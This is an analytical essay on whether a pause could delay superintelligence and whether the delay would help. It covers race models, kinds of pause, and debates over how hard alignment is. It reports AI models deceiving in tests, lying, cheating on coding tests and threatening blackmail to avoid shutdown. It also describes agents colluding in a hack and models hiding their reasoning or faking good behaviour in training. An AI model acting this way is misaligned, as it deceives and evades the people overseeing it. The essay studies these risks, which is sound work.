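Grace thinks people often hold back valuable technologies over worries about safety or ethics, which would be rare if economic incentives always won. The FDA, the American drug regulator, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacteria killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Covid vaccines went through full trials while many people died waiting for them. Biologists organized a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists combine from different organisms), then agreed on guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. Grace also lists nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering, genetically modified food and human cloning.

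Barnett and colleagues anticipate some of these examples. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams could replace it at nearly the same cost. They answer that even fully developed cloning would take many decades to give a country a meaningful advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They think nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI, since no conventional weapon is nearly as powerful. Many countries built nuclear weapons despite international efforts to prevent it.

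They are right that AI's rewards are larger than cloning's and would come sooner. A company can sell a better model within weeks, whereas a cloned child takes twenty years to grow up. This makes a long ban on AI harder to keep than the one on cloning, and is a good reason not to expect restraint without enforcement. But Grace's medical examples are harder to dismiss. Governments stood to gain an immediate and enormous economic benefit from Covid vaccines and had no good substitute, yet most still waited for the trials to finish. The delay lasted only months, but that is the timescale that matters for a late pause.

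The history of nuclear weapons does not clearly support the determinists either. Grace counts non-proliferation among the world's impressive feats of coordination, and only a few states have ever had a nuclear arsenal. But most of the restraint came after the first bombs existed. A treaty that stops the tenth country from building superintelligence would be of little use if the first country's system had already escaped human control. The nuclear case is more encouraging about enforcement. Inspectors can look for the special materials that bombs need, and they could similarly look for large numbers of advanced chips.

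Barnett and colleagues give three more cases in which restriction failed. Catholic monarchies censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to control strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as software spread over the internet. In all three cases people could easily copy or hide a design. The same is true of AI algorithms, but not of the factories that make advanced chips or the data centres that use them. A policy that eventually fails may also slow things down first, and it is unclear from these three cases by how much.

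Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as if it were overwhelming. If a delay can't last forever, they count it as no delay, and if a regulation would miss one dangerous project, they call it worthless. She thinks this is a bad habit, because the outcome usually depends on how strong each force is. A rule that covers nine out of ten large AI projects might delay superintelligence by years if the tenth is far behind, or by days if the tenth is in the lead.

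Slowing down can also be much less dramatic than a ban. Grace counts any reduction in the speed of AI progress as slowing down, including funding cuts and a shift of researchers from riskier to safer work. Companies could publish fewer of the results that help their rivals, as physicists did in the 1940s when they withheld nuclear research that might have helped Germany. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centres, export restrictions on chips and laws that make it harder to lay off workers would probably slow AI a little, even if governments adopted them for other reasons. Governments are therefore probably already moving the date slightly.

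### Replies to Mechanize

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago objects to the claims about both order and dates. He co-founded Workshop Labs, a company that builds AI to assist people instead of replacing them, so he has a commercial interest in the dispute, as Mechanize's founders do. With the title, he compares Mechanize's founders to John Calvin, who taught that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

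Drago gives examples of societies that had the ingredients for a technology but did not use it. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but not on carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draft animals, but he replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the sky in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. The recipe for Roman concrete stayed lost for nearly two thousand years.

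A determinist could answer that carts, clockwork and good concrete all spread in the end. Drago says this answer makes the theory unfalsifiable, because any technology that people haven't adopted yet can always arrive later. He makes the same complaint about importance, since determinists can say that anything people built early wasn't decisive and that anything they declined to build can't have been important. This is a little unfair, because Barnett and colleagues do say that a technology with quick and overwhelming advantages that people gave up for good would count as a counterexample. But they never say how quick or overwhelming the advantages must be. Their view would be easier to test if it made a prediction about time, for instance that a two-year ban on large training runs would delay full automation by less than six months.

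Drago's best example of steering is renewable energy. Wind and solar power long cost more than coal, but governments subsidized them and investors funded them until they could compete. He also argues that AI arrived early because of choices that did not maximize profit. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit, and OpenAI released ChatGPT although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that humanity is decades closer to general intelligence than it would otherwise have been, and cites the sharp fall in experts' forecasts since 2020. The forecasts can't support that conclusion, because experts may simply have learned that general intelligence was easier to build than they thought. But his examples make it plausible that a few decisions moved the date by some years.

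If decisions could make AI arrive sooner, the people who make such decisions now have some power to delay it. Drago notes that very few people can push the most advanced AI forward, which is why Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. If progress depended only on these people and a tenth of them quit, work that would have taken five years would take about five years and seven months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because companies would train replacements and use AI to do some of the work.

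The newsletter essay *Water Above the Ocean* accepts a good deal of determinism. Its writer thinks the way a society produces its goods largely shapes its politics, and so worries that governments may treat citizens badly once AI removes the need for their labour. But the essay also points out that societies can resist incentives to change, just as not all of the world's water is in the sea and some has been ice for over a million years. Thailand still has a powerful king, and the Amish still live without much modern technology.

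The same writer argues that how a change happens matters even when the change is inevitable. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people lost their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Automating the economy faster gives society less time to plan, which makes the change riskier. The writer does not want the United States to stop alone, and accepts that people would also die because of delay, for example in road accidents that self-driving cars would have prevented. The writer says speed may be worth the extra risk, but that Mechanize's founders should argue for that openly and not present themselves as powerless to affect what happens.

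### Why a race makes it hard to wait

The historical cases suggest that people can delay a technology when enough of them want to. A race can prevent such a delay even if every competitor would prefer to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman explain how in *Racing to the precipice* (2016), which presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

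Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

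Consider two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ (delta). If the leader wins with safety *s*, the follower gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower could instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ. It will do so if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*

which is the same as *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. If it tries to be more careful than that, it loses to a team that is less careful.

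Suppose making the AI completely safe would take 24 months of extra work. The table gives the chance of disaster when the leader takes as much care as it can without losing the race.

| Leader's advantage | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| 6 months | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 12 months | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At full enmity, the leader can spend time on safety equal to its lead. With less enmity it can spend longer, because the follower would rather let a careful rival win than win recklessly. Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Diplomacy between the competitors can therefore give them more time for safety research, even if neither gives up the race.

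Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that a race usually becomes more dangerous with more teams, and can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. When enmity is 1, the teams' capabilities vary over a range as wide as the full cost of safety, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If every team knows every team's capability, the average chance rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Teams that know they are nearly equal cut almost all their precautions, whereas teams that don't know how they compare have less reason to. Publishing how capable each model is could therefore speed up a race, although publishing how safe it is might do the opposite.

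In the model, teams can't make agreements. If the leader and the follower both promised to take every precaution, they would slow down by the same amount, so the leader would still win, and its AI would be safe. The follower would also be better off unless its enmity was total, because a rival's safe victory is worth more to it than a risky one. But the follower would be tempted to break the promise and overtake, so the agreement would work only if each side could check on the other. Competition therefore makes it hard for one careful company to move the date, but several companies could move it much more easily if they could verify what the others were doing.

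Grace reports a related objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that people who worry about AI would mostly slow down American companies and the developers friendliest to safety, so more reckless developers would reach superintelligence first. In the model, this reduces the leader's advantage, which raises the risk. This is a good objection to pressure that falls only on the most careful developers, but a much weaker one to limits on chips, which would slow careful and careless developers alike.

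### Three ways to pause

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause, which differ in who stops and for how long. The table describes each kind and the main ways he thinks it could backfire.

| Kind of pause | How long it could last | Main ways it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The leading developer spends its lead on safety | Until a competitor catches up | The lead is too short to be useful |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Longer, depending on politics | Work moves abroad or into the military, or rules add cost without safety |
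| Countries agree on a prohibition | Potentially forever | Some countries cheat, or enforcement becomes oppressive |

He finds the first kind relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it can't turn into a permanent ban because it ends when a rival catches up. But in 2026 he thought it was unclear which developer was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. That might be enough time for the burst of safety progress he expects just after AGI appears, but not for research that takes years. If the evidence of danger were very clear, the competitor might agree to stop too, perhaps with some encouragement from its government, and the pause could last longer.

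A national moratorium would bind every developer in the country, so no domestic rival could take advantage of another's caution, but foreign rivals still could. Bostrom worries that work might continue in less cooperative countries or underground. If the government exempts national security, researchers might move from civilian companies to military projects, where they would face less public scrutiny and put more effort into destructive uses. That could also make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize power. Poorly designed rules might slow useful products without reducing the real dangers, and lead companies to spend their time on paperwork instead of safety research.

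Bostrom thinks that a moratorium designed by officials for practical reasons is less likely to last too long than one that follows a mass political movement against AI, because such a movement might make the idea of superintelligence shameful. A government could instead allow developers to build and release AGI once they have met safety standards. He considers this better in theory, because the pause would end when the danger had fallen, but he doubts that anyone could write precise enough standards. His doubt is reasonable because there is no good measure of safety.

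An international prohibition deals with foreign rivals, and if it has no military exemption, it also avoids pushing the work into secret weapons programmes. But it has to be enforced everywhere. If enforcement is weak, development continues in countries that refuse to join and in the hidden projects of those that cheat, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict. Strong enforcement leaves no country where AI could advance, so the ban might become permanent, and the organization enforcing it might grow into a worldwide system of control.

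Bostrom explains how a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. He compares it to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps putting it off for another minute. When the agreed launch date arrives, the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer, and they may do so again at the next date. This could happen even if each of them is perfectly consistent. If those in power are usually neither very old nor very ill, each new group of leaders will have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. Competition would normally end the delays, so the danger is greatest when a single body controls the date.

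The harm from an overlong pause depends on whose interests count. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, an unnecessary extra decade would add about a 1% risk of extinction. About 22% of the people now alive would die during that decade, on Bostrom's assumptions about death rates. Concern for existing people is therefore a stronger reason to insist on a fixed end date than concern for humanity's survival. Someone who cares mainly about survival should worry more about a pause that collapses early, especially if developers can then use new chips and algorithms that accumulated during it.

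Even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause can do harm. If people call for a pause, are ignored, and no catastrophe follows, the public may take later warnings less seriously. The campaign might also convince governments that AI is a strategic prize and make them race harder, or lead AI companies to push safety researchers aside. Bostrom admits that it could equally raise funding for safety research, as a compromise that companies find easier to accept than a pause. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes, so his list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

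Some of the dangers are smaller if the agreement is short and limited. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced when dangerous systems were close, neither could safely stop alone. Bostrom suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle. Such a pause would need far less policing than a worldwide ban, since it would involve only a few very large sites, and each country could resume if the other broke the agreement.

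## The claim that the date makes little difference

A limited agreement between the American and Chinese governments might delay superintelligence by several years, but some people doubt that the delay would change much. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope expect a good outcome because they think alignment is easy enough for ordinary development to achieve. Roman Yampolskiy expects a bad one because he thinks no amount of research could make a superintelligence fully controllable. On either view, the outcome would be much the same in 2040 as in 2030. Others think the outcome depends on how people build AI and how much they hand over to it, so a delay would not help unless those choices changed.

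### If ordinary development makes AI safe

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argues that nobody gets a complex system exactly right at the first attempt, so engineers need repeated feedback on how it behaves in order to correct it. Belrose thinks AI developers can do this unusually well because a neural network is a "white box", meaning that they can read and change every number inside it. Parents can't do that with a child's brain and have to rely on example, reward and punishment, yet most children grow up to share their culture's values and treat other people decently.

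The developers' main tool is gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. A program calculates which small change to each of the model's weights would most improve its score, makes all the changes at once, and repeats. Belrose argues that a model can hardly hide anything from gradient descent, because the calculation covers all of its internal activity. If part of the network were working on a secret plan to kill people, that part would add nothing to the score, and training would probably put it to some other use.

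Belrose also expects progress to be gradual unless a pause disrupts it. Each new model would then be only modestly stronger than the last, and developers could use the older, well-tested model to help align the new one. In a later essay, *AI is easy to control*, she and Pope argue that developers can keep doing this up to very high levels of capability. Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

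In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope also reject the common argument that an AI will probably scheme against its developers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. They are right that counting possibilities isn't enough. A large network could memorise its training examples in vastly more ways than it could learn the general rule behind them, but training often finds the general rule. To estimate how likely an AI is to have bad goals, we need to know which goals training favours.

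If Belrose is right, extra time has little value and a pause could do harm. She points out that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She thinks the theories they produced did very little good and may have misled people, and she expects a pause to bring back those conditions. This history is a good argument against a pause in 2010, but it is a weaker one against a pause today, because researchers now have models far stronger than GPT-3 that they are still learning to understand. Gurnee and colleagues, for example, developed the Jacobian lens by studying existing models.

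In the discussion of Byrnes's post, Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research raised the most useful objection to the idea that each generation can control the next. He accepted that it works if each generation can make sure the next is truly aligned. But developers might achieve only a weaker kind of control, using safeguards to get useful work out of models they can't fully trust. Such models might behave well until their work became too difficult for people to check, and then turn on humanity. Small risks also add up. If each of ten generations had a 1% chance of going irrecoverably wrong, the total risk would be almost 10%. To keep the total at 1%, each step would have to succeed 99.9% of the time.

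Greenblatt also suggested that avoiding a catastrophe from AIs one step smarter than humans might take the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years. He was somewhat optimistic that AI could do that much work if people could get a delay of one to three years at a critical point. So someone can expect AI to do most of the alignment research and still think that whether it finishes depends on a short delay.

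Byrnes's main objection is that an easy solution is no use if people don't apply it. Somebody who wants to make money or win a war may deliberately build an AI that relentlessly pursues that goal. A few people would welcome AI replacing humanity. For these reasons Byrnes would expect a takeover even if the technical problem were easy. Extra time could still help, but governments would need to use it to make rules and build defences.

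He also argues that Belrose and Pope's case applies only to AI trained much like today's language models. Belrose replied that it applies to almost any system whose internals developers can adjust directly. That may be true of correcting a system in the laboratory, but it is less reassuring about one that keeps learning after release, because the system in use will differ somewhat from the one developers tested.

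### What later models have shown

In September 2023, Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be substantially more aligned. Since then, alignment has got worse and then better. According to Leike (2026) in *Alignment is not solved*, it got worse when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, its o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, was worried enough to write an internal memo about it.

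The trend then reversed. Anthropic measures alignment with an AI auditor that puts a model into a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model judges the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Leike says simple changes to training were very effective, which is what we would expect if Belrose's argument is right.

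These scores may overstate how well the models behave. Leike reports that from Sonnet 4.5 onwards, misbehaviour such as blackmail fell to almost zero, but Sonnet 4.5 sometimes threatened blackmail once researchers suppressed its recognition that the scenario was fictional. Leike thinks this recognition explains only a small part of the progress. When Anthropic removed some training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became less suspicious and better behaved.

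A more serious limit is that people can still understand what these models do. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but thinks developers have faced only the easy versions of the problem. When a model misbehaved, it usually wrote its bad reasons where people could read them. He expects later models to hide such reasons better. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its written reasoning would make hiding them easier.

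Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, worries most about training models to pursue goals in the real world over long periods, as a chief executive does. Money, influence and avoiding shutdown help with almost any long-term goal, so this training would reward models for seeking them. A model that had acquired a goal of its own would also have a reason to behave well during training, so that nobody changed the goal. Early in 2024 he estimated a 20% to 25% chance that this problem would be catastrophic. It was still his greatest concern in November 2025 because developers had done little training of that kind, so models' good behaviour so far is almost no evidence about this danger. Their behaviour is strong evidence about some other dangers. For example, he lowered his estimate of the danger from learning to predict text from 5–10% to 1–5%, because models had grown much larger without the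 problem appearing.

In March 2026 the computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion. He called this perhaps the most important good news on AI safety so far, because developers could then use models to monitor one another. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who had doubted until then that a serious loss of control was plausible in the next few years. The agents were not acting as monitors, and they were far from superintelligent. But if models will cooperate on something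 forbidden, developers can't assume they would report each other.

People who know this evidence still disagree widely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Greenblatt, by contrast, thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. He thinks it could fall to a similar level, 7%, but only with international coordination and large investments in safety.

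Hubinger uses a scale by the Anthropic researcher Chris Olah, on which alignment might be as easy as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo programme, or as hard as P versus NP, an unsolved problem in mathematics. Even the easy end of that scale is not entirely comforting. Exploding boilers killed thousands of people in the nineteenth century, and engineers were able to learn from the explosions because no single one killed everyone.

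### If no amount of research is enough

Yampolskiy (2022) draws on several fields to argue that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled, and gives a shorter version of the argument in Daily Philosophy's *The Uncontrollability of AI*. He says computer scientists normally show that a problem isn't one of those known to be unsolvable before they invest in it. Nobody has done this for controlling superintelligence, and he knows of no rigorous argument that it is possible even in principle.

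The lack of a proof that superintelligence can be controlled is a reason for caution, but it doesn't make control impossible. Engineers built aeroplanes without first proving that people could fly safely. Yampolskiy's conclusion needs positive reasons why control must fail.

Computer science has results that look like such reasons. Suppose a checker could correctly predict whether any given program will ever do harm. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself, does harm if the checker predicts that it won't, and does nothing if the checker predicts that it will. The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no checker can be right about every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any question about what programs do.

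But developers need only one superintelligence they can trust, not a way to check every possible program, and they can choose a design that makes checking easier. Programmers already write some software so that they can prove it will never make certain kinds of error. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could be simple enough for such a proof, or whether anyone could define "harm" precisely enough, and the theorem doesn't settle either question.

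A proof that perfect control is impossible would also be little help in estimating how likely a disaster is. It would show only that a superintelligence always has some chance of escaping control, and that chance could be large or small. If the chance is 1% every year, the probability that people lose control within a century is 63%. If it is one in a million every year, the probability is 0.01%. If it starts at 1% but halves every year as people and trusted AIs improve the safeguards, the total probability is only about 2%, however long people wait.

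To show that time is useless, Yampolskiy would have to show that the risk stays high whatever researchers do. It may be, for example, that no mind can reliably judge a much more intelligent one, even through a chain of intermediate AIs. But this is a claim about how well particular methods work, and evidence about those methods could support or weaken it. Yampolskiy has also welcomed extra time for safety work. He can consistently hold both views, because partial control may be worth having and people could use the time to decide against building the system.

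### If the method matters more than the date

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are as pessimistic as Yampolskiy about the present course, but for a different reason. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a paper by their critics, they believe that if developers train future AIs with methods like today's, the AIs will have preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. This claim is about training methods and contains no date, so it implies that a superintelligence built in 2045 would be just as dangerous as one built in 2030, unless research in the meantime had changed how developers train AIs.

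Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many descendants, but people came to want other things, and many now use contraception. Training might likewise produce an AI that wants something other than what its developers rewarded. Belrose answers that the better comparison is with the brain's reward system, whose role developers take over when they train an AI. That system reliably gives people empathy, parental feelings and a desire for revenge, and an anthropologist 100,000 years ago might have predicted that those would last. Her comparison is closer to how training works, but the example of revenge shows that developers could predict what an AI will want and still have reason to worry.

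In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the problems he considers central, such as how to aim an AI at any chosen goal. He says people wrongly believe he considers alignment extraordinarily difficult on a purely technical level. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. Methods that worked on weaker models would then stop working. In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, he writes that developers who got it wrong would die rather than get a chance to retrain the model.

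For Soares, ten more years could reduce the risk a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the research done in that time. Suppose, for illustration, that transition risk is 95% and would fall by 10% a year if all alignment research addressed the central problems. After ten years it would be about 33%. If only a twentieth of the research did so, and the risk fell a twentieth as fast, it would still be 90%. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want both a global ban and a different approach to alignment. The present work would not solve the problem even with the extra years, and a better approach might not succeed in time without a ban. In 2022 Soares thought the date mattered enough that bringing AGI forward by even two years could be fatal.

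The critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The complaint is partly fair. If good behaviour in weaker models never counts against the prediction, decisive evidence can arrive only when it is too late to use. But researchers can test parts of the prediction earlier. Hubinger proposes deliberately creating the suspected flaws in current models, including those that long-term training might produce, and testing whether safety methods remove them. Soares's view would become less likely if the methods kept working as the models grew more capable. If they kept failing at the same point, developers would have a reason to change their approach before building anything stronger.

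### If people lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on people. In the United States, workers earn about 60% of national income and consumers account for about 70% of spending. To make money, a company therefore has to employ people and sell them things they like, and a government needs a productive population to tax.

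If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these reasons weaken. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions will lose to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these changes reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money influencing politics and public opinion. People might at first be richer than ever while losing their say over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AIs would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

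Each step may be in somebody's interest, so aligning individual systems doesn't solve the problem. When an obedient AI recommends that a manager replace the staff, no alignment failure has occurred. But alignment would help more than this suggests. People with trustworthy AI advisers could ask where a policy was leading and get an honest answer, and could use AI to negotiate agreements that none of them could manage alone. They would have to do so while they still had enough power to enforce those agreements. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

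Delaying superintelligence might not delay disempowerment at all. It requires only AI that can replace most workers and officials, and a pause could easily begin after such AI exists. Suppose developers stop there for ten years while companies keep adopting existing AI, and workers' share of income shrinks by a tenth each year. That share would fall from 60% to about 21% before anyone built a superintelligence. Alignment researchers might have made excellent use of the decade, but citizens would have much less power to decide what the superintelligence was for.

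An earlier pause, or limits on how quickly companies replace people, would give governments time to act while voters and workers still had leverage. They might spread ownership of AI companies more widely or give citizens a legal share of the profits. Barak thinks society's failure to prepare is perhaps the best argument for a pause, but he considers a pause impractical and isn't confident that governments would use the time wisely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual-disempowerment scenarios, observes that these scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people did interrupt it, the outcome would depend on what AI could already do by then and on what people changed during the pause.

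### Three possible worlds

An example with illustrative numbers shows how much the value of a delay depends on these disagreements. Suppose there are three possible worlds. In the easy world, superintelligence carries a 2% risk of existential catastrophe at any date. In the solvable world, the risk is 80% now and falls by a tenth of its level each year, so after ten years it is about 28%. In the insoluble world, the risk is 99% at any date.

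Nobody knows which world we live in, so we give each a probability and take the average.

| Probability of the easy, solvable and insoluble worlds | Total risk if superintelligence arrives now | Total risk after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 53% | 32% |
| 60%, 10%, 30% | 39% | 34% |

A ten-year delay helps only in the solvable world, where it reduces risk by 52 percentage points. It therefore reduces total risk by 52 points multiplied by the probability of that world, or about 21 points in the top row and five in the bottom row. Someone who uses the bottom row is less worried about an arrival today, but also expects to gain much less from waiting. We can't infer how much a person should value a delay just from how dangerous they think superintelligence is.

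Whether a gain of five points justifies a ten-year delay depends on the aim. If the aim is humanity's survival and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the delay adds a risk of about 1%, so waiting is worthwhile in both rows. Even if the solvable world had a probability of only 2%, with the rest split two to one between easy and insoluble, waiting would still be slightly better. To reject the delay on these grounds, a person would have to be almost certain that research makes no difference.

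A ten-year delay would lengthen the average remaining life of people now alive in the top row and shorten it in the bottom row. On the assumptions of Bostrom's simplest model, they would live about 660 more years on average in the top row if the launch happened now, and about 750 if it happened after ten years. In the bottom row, they would live about 860 more years with a launch now and about 730 with the delay, because more than a fifth of them would die during the wait and the launch would be only slightly safer. People who share Bostrom's aim can therefore disagree about a ten-year delay simply because they disagree about how likely alignment is to be solvable.

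The example assumes that any ten years would reduce the risk in the solvable world by the same amount. If Soares is right about current research, that risk would fall by 10% a year only after researchers had changed direction, and by much less before then. The example also leaves out gradual disempowerment, which might make the easy world more dangerous over time if people handed over their influence to weaker systems while they waited.

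### Why time can matter even if alignment is insoluble

In the insoluble world, alignment research can never succeed, so waiting never makes a launch safe. But a delay could still save humanity if people discovered the danger in the extra years and decided not to launch. Suppose that this happens half the time during a ten-year delay, and that people who give up on superintelligence avoid its risk altogether. The total risk after ten years then falls from 32% to 22% in the top row of the table, and from 34% to 19% in the bottom row. In the bottom row, the delay now removes 20 percentage points of risk instead of five, and three-quarters of that reduction comes from the insoluble world.

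Researchers might find that every alignment method breaks down at about the same level of capability, or that tests before launch repeatedly miss flaws the researchers planted. Either result would be a good reason not to build a stronger system, even if alignment hasn't been proved impossible and somebody might solve it a century later. Hubinger says one purpose of studying deliberately flawed models is to gather evidence that the hard problems are real, which could persuade the rest of the world to invest in solving them.

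People would also have to act on what they learned. If researchers discovered the danger 80% of the time but governments and companies stopped only a quarter of the time when they did, the delay would prevent a launch in just 20% of cases. The total risk in the bottom row would then be about 28% instead of 19%. Even if researchers always discovered the danger, the delay would prevent a launch in only 25% of cases. Greater willingness to stop could help much more, but a developer with a rival close behind may be unwilling however clear the evidence is.

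Giving up on superintelligence has downsides too, but a launch with a 99% risk would be worse for humanity's survival unless humanity had less than a 1% chance of surviving without superintelligence. Giving up because of a false alarm would do much more harm. If misleading results stopped a launch in the easy world, people would lose a 98% chance of a good outcome and might never find out they had been wrong.
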